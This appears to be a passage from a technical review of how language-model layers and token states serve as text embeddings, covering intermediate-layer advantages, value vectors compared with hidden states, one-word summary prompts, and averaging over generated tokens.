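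Skean and colleagues tested every layer's states as embeddings. Their models included the autoregressive transformers Pythia and Llama 3, BERT, which reads text in both directions, and Mamba, a state-space model. On nearly all 32 tasks, at least one intermediate layer outperformed the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

The number of tasks on which another layer beats the final layer is weak evidence that the top layers are worse. If all the layers of a 24-layer model were equally good and differed only by chance, the final layer would score highest on about one task in 24, so another layer would score highest on about 31 of the 32. The size of the improvement and the repeated peak near the middle are better evidence.

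To explain the peak, Skean and colleagues measured how widely the token states of a text spread out. They calculated the dot products between all pairs of token states, took the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, and divided each by their sum to get shares p_i. The entropy is then

S = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

The entropy S is 0 if all the states point in the same direction and log 4 if they spread evenly over four directions. In Pythia, the entropy dropped markedly in the middle layers, while in BERT it stayed high. The researchers interpret the drop as compression, in which the middle layers filter out detail and keep what matters for the tasks.

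A few dimensions with very high variance can also lower the entropy, even if the other dimensions lose no information. Belrose and colleagues found that two such dimensions dominated the hidden states of Pythia 12B from layer 4 onwards. So the drop in entropy alone doesn't show that the model discarded anything.

Four image models that weren't autoregressive became steadily more accurate up to their final layers, whereas AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image, did best in its middle layers, as language models do. This fits the idea that the top layers do worse because they specialise in predicting the next item. BERT complicates this explanation because it isn't autoregressive, yet its middle layers also beat its last one. However, its top layers have to identify masked words, which may have a similar effect.

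### Attention values and hidden states

The similarity between two hidden states depends on the components that contribute most to their length. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried making embeddings from value vectors instead, the vectors that attention copies from one position to another. They averaged these over all tokens and a few layers, without further training. The table gives average scores on 14 embedding tasks for Llama-2 7B (32 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers).

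| Embedding | Llama-2 7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token's state, final layer | 33.1 | 23.9 |
| Weighted average of states, final layer | 40.5 | 28.0 |
| Average of states, selected layers | 33.1 | 32.9 |
| Average of values, same selected layers | 52.3 | 51.6 |

The selected layers were 20 to 27 in Llama-2 and five layers between 26 and 31 in Qwen3. Value vectors scored almost 20 points higher than hidden states, although Qwen3's value vectors are a quarter as long as its hidden states.

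The ranking of hidden states and values reversed when Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to predict the next token. The probe was 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate with hidden states than with values. This is unsurprising for the final layer, since the model is trained to predict the next token from that layer's hidden state.

These results could suggest that hidden states lack the meaning of the sentence and values contain it. But this can't be right, because a layer computes each value from the hidden state below it:

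v = W_V · norm(h)

The value vectors are the hidden states multiplied by a fixed matrix, so they can't hold any information about the sentence that the hidden states at the same tokens lack. But the multiplication can change how much each part of the state counts towards similarity. Suppose two sentences have the states (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the first number helps predict the next token and the second reflects the meaning. Their cosine similarity is 0.98. If the value matrix shrinks the first number to a tenth, the vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the similarity falls to 0.

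The contrast shows that an upper-layer state can contain plenty of sentence-level information and still be a poor embedding. This agrees with the probing result from vision-language models, in which the final scores still revealed an object's size when the answer was only "Yes" or "No". Fine-tuning results also support this. After Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2 for embedding tasks, averaged final-layer states scored 61.3 and averaged values scored 62.1. With Qwen3, the states scored slightly higher than the values. This evidence is weaker than the formula because fine-tuning may also have changed what the layers compute.

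Values also change with depth differently from hidden states. In Llama-2, values from layers between 20% and 50% of the way up scored 42.1 on average, those between 50% and 85% scored 51.8, and those in the top 15% scored 49.4. In a separate test of matching the first part of a long document with its second part, values improved steadily with depth, while hidden states did well only in the earliest layers and recovered only partly near the top. This is fairly good evidence for a version of the quality claim, since upper-layer values represent the text better than lower-layer ones. However, each embedding was an average over all tokens, so these results don't show that any single position had collected the whole sentence.

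Embedding scores measure whether the distances between texts are useful, so a layer can score well and still omit much of the sentence. A vector that recorded only the topic of a news article could cluster articles well while losing who did what to whom. Clause order, which probes recover best around the middle layers, might barely affect the score on such a benchmark.

### Asking for the sentence in one word

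The last token of a sentence is often a full stop, and the next sentence may well begin with "The" or "It" whatever came before. A final state that predicts the next token accurately therefore needn't reflect much of what the sentence said. Sentences about different things can also lead to the same next word. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, someone reports that a merger is "done", and someone reports the same of a surgical procedure.

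A prompt can make good next-token prediction require a summary of the sentence. PromptEOL puts the text into the template "This sentence: [text] means in one word:" and takes the state at the last token. A likely next token is then a word for the sentence's meaning, such as "merger" or "surgery". Because the state also has to give suitable scores to many related words, it can distinguish between sentences that share the same top word.

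With this prompt, the average score of the last token's final state rose from 33.1 to 43.6 in Llama-2 and from 23.9 to 41.8 in Qwen3. The improvement was largest on tasks that compare sentence similarity with human ratings, including one where Llama-2's score rose from 45.7 to 75.3.

A one-word summary leaves out a lot, though. Llama-2's score for recognising duplicate questions fell from 47.0 to 26.1, perhaps because such questions differ in details that the summary omits. Qwen3's score on the same task rose, but from a very low 9.8. MetaEOL, which combines the states from eight different prompts, reached averages of 50.8 and 52.7, which suggests that no single prompt brings everything useful into the last token's state.

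In the same study, Zhang and colleagues tested more directly what attention gathers at the last token. They used the combined output of the last token's attention heads in layers 20 to 27 of Llama-2 instead of the final state. These vectors are sums of the values at all positions, weighted by the last token's attention. They scored 32.3 without the one-word prompt and 52.0 with it, the latter being about the same as the score for the plain average of values over the whole text.

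Most of those eight layers are in the last third of the model. Attention there can evidently deliver a usable summary of a sentence to the last token, but it works much better when the next word depends on such a summary. This gives the transfer claim some support under special conditions. The upper layers may not have been necessary, however, because lower layers may already have delivered the same information. The heads may also have taken it from template words such as "means", which come after the sentence and could have collected its meaning first. Blocking attention to the original sentence in layers 20 to 27 would help to distinguish these possibilities.

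### Averaging over generated tokens

A model can also produce a description longer than one word. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B only the caption of an image and told it to imagine the scene. They recorded the final-layer state at each of the 128 tokens it wrote.

They judged the states by comparing them with embeddings of the captioned images from DINOv2, a vision model. For 1,024 captions, they used the language model's states to calculate the similarity between every pair of captions, and DINOv2's embeddings to calculate the similarity between the corresponding images. Their alignment score is high when the two sets of similarities agree. Because the score summarises relations across the whole collection, it can't be used to tell whether the model represented a particular caption correctly.

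Averaging the states of all generated tokens gave higher alignment than the state at any single token, and much higher alignment than averaging over the prompt's tokens (0.410 against 0.184). The prompt average only matched the best tokens near the prompt's end. The causal mask hides later words from a caption's early tokens, while generated tokens can all attend to the complete caption.

Wang and colleagues conclude that different tokens capture complementary aspects of the scene, because combining the first, middle and last thirds of the generated text gave better alignment than any third alone. Combining separate generations from one prompt also gave better alignment than any single generation. They saw similar gains from combining parts of a generation on maths and science questions, using correct solutions as references, and on protein descriptions, using protein structures.

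Another explanation is that every state contains the same scene information, plus a part that helps predict only its own next token. If those token-specific parts are unrelated to one another, averaging 128 states shrinks them to about one eleventh of their size and leaves the shared information intact. To check for an effect of averaging alone, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the average and also shuffled the pairing of captions and images. The average without noise had higher alignment than the noisy one when the pairs were correct, but not when they were shuffled. This rules out the possibility that averaging improves alignment with any reference, but it doesn't distinguish complementary information from shared information that the token-specific parts obscure.

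On either explanation, the newest token's state is not the best available summary, even though that token can attend to the prompt and everything written since. It doesn't need to be, because later tokens can attend to the earlier ones again. Each position therefore seems to aggregate information selectively. Next-token prediction may not require any single state that summarises everything, so a search for one may fail.

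Late layers had high alignment for generated tokens, whereas intermediate layers were best for prompt tokens. Wang and colleagues do not explain this difference. It may arise because most of the next words in a description of a scene are about that scene. An average of 128 next-word predictions would then describe the scene fairly well, much as the one-word prompt turns a single prediction into a summary.

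One of their experiments fits this explanation less well. When they inserted the phrase "Let me recall what I know" at the start of an answer, alignment rose sharply before any words about the scene had appeared. Words about the scene may already have been likely to follow, so the state could still have been predicting them. But it could also have held information about the scene for later use. That would mean the upper layers hold more than a prediction of the next word, even at the position where the model is predicting it.
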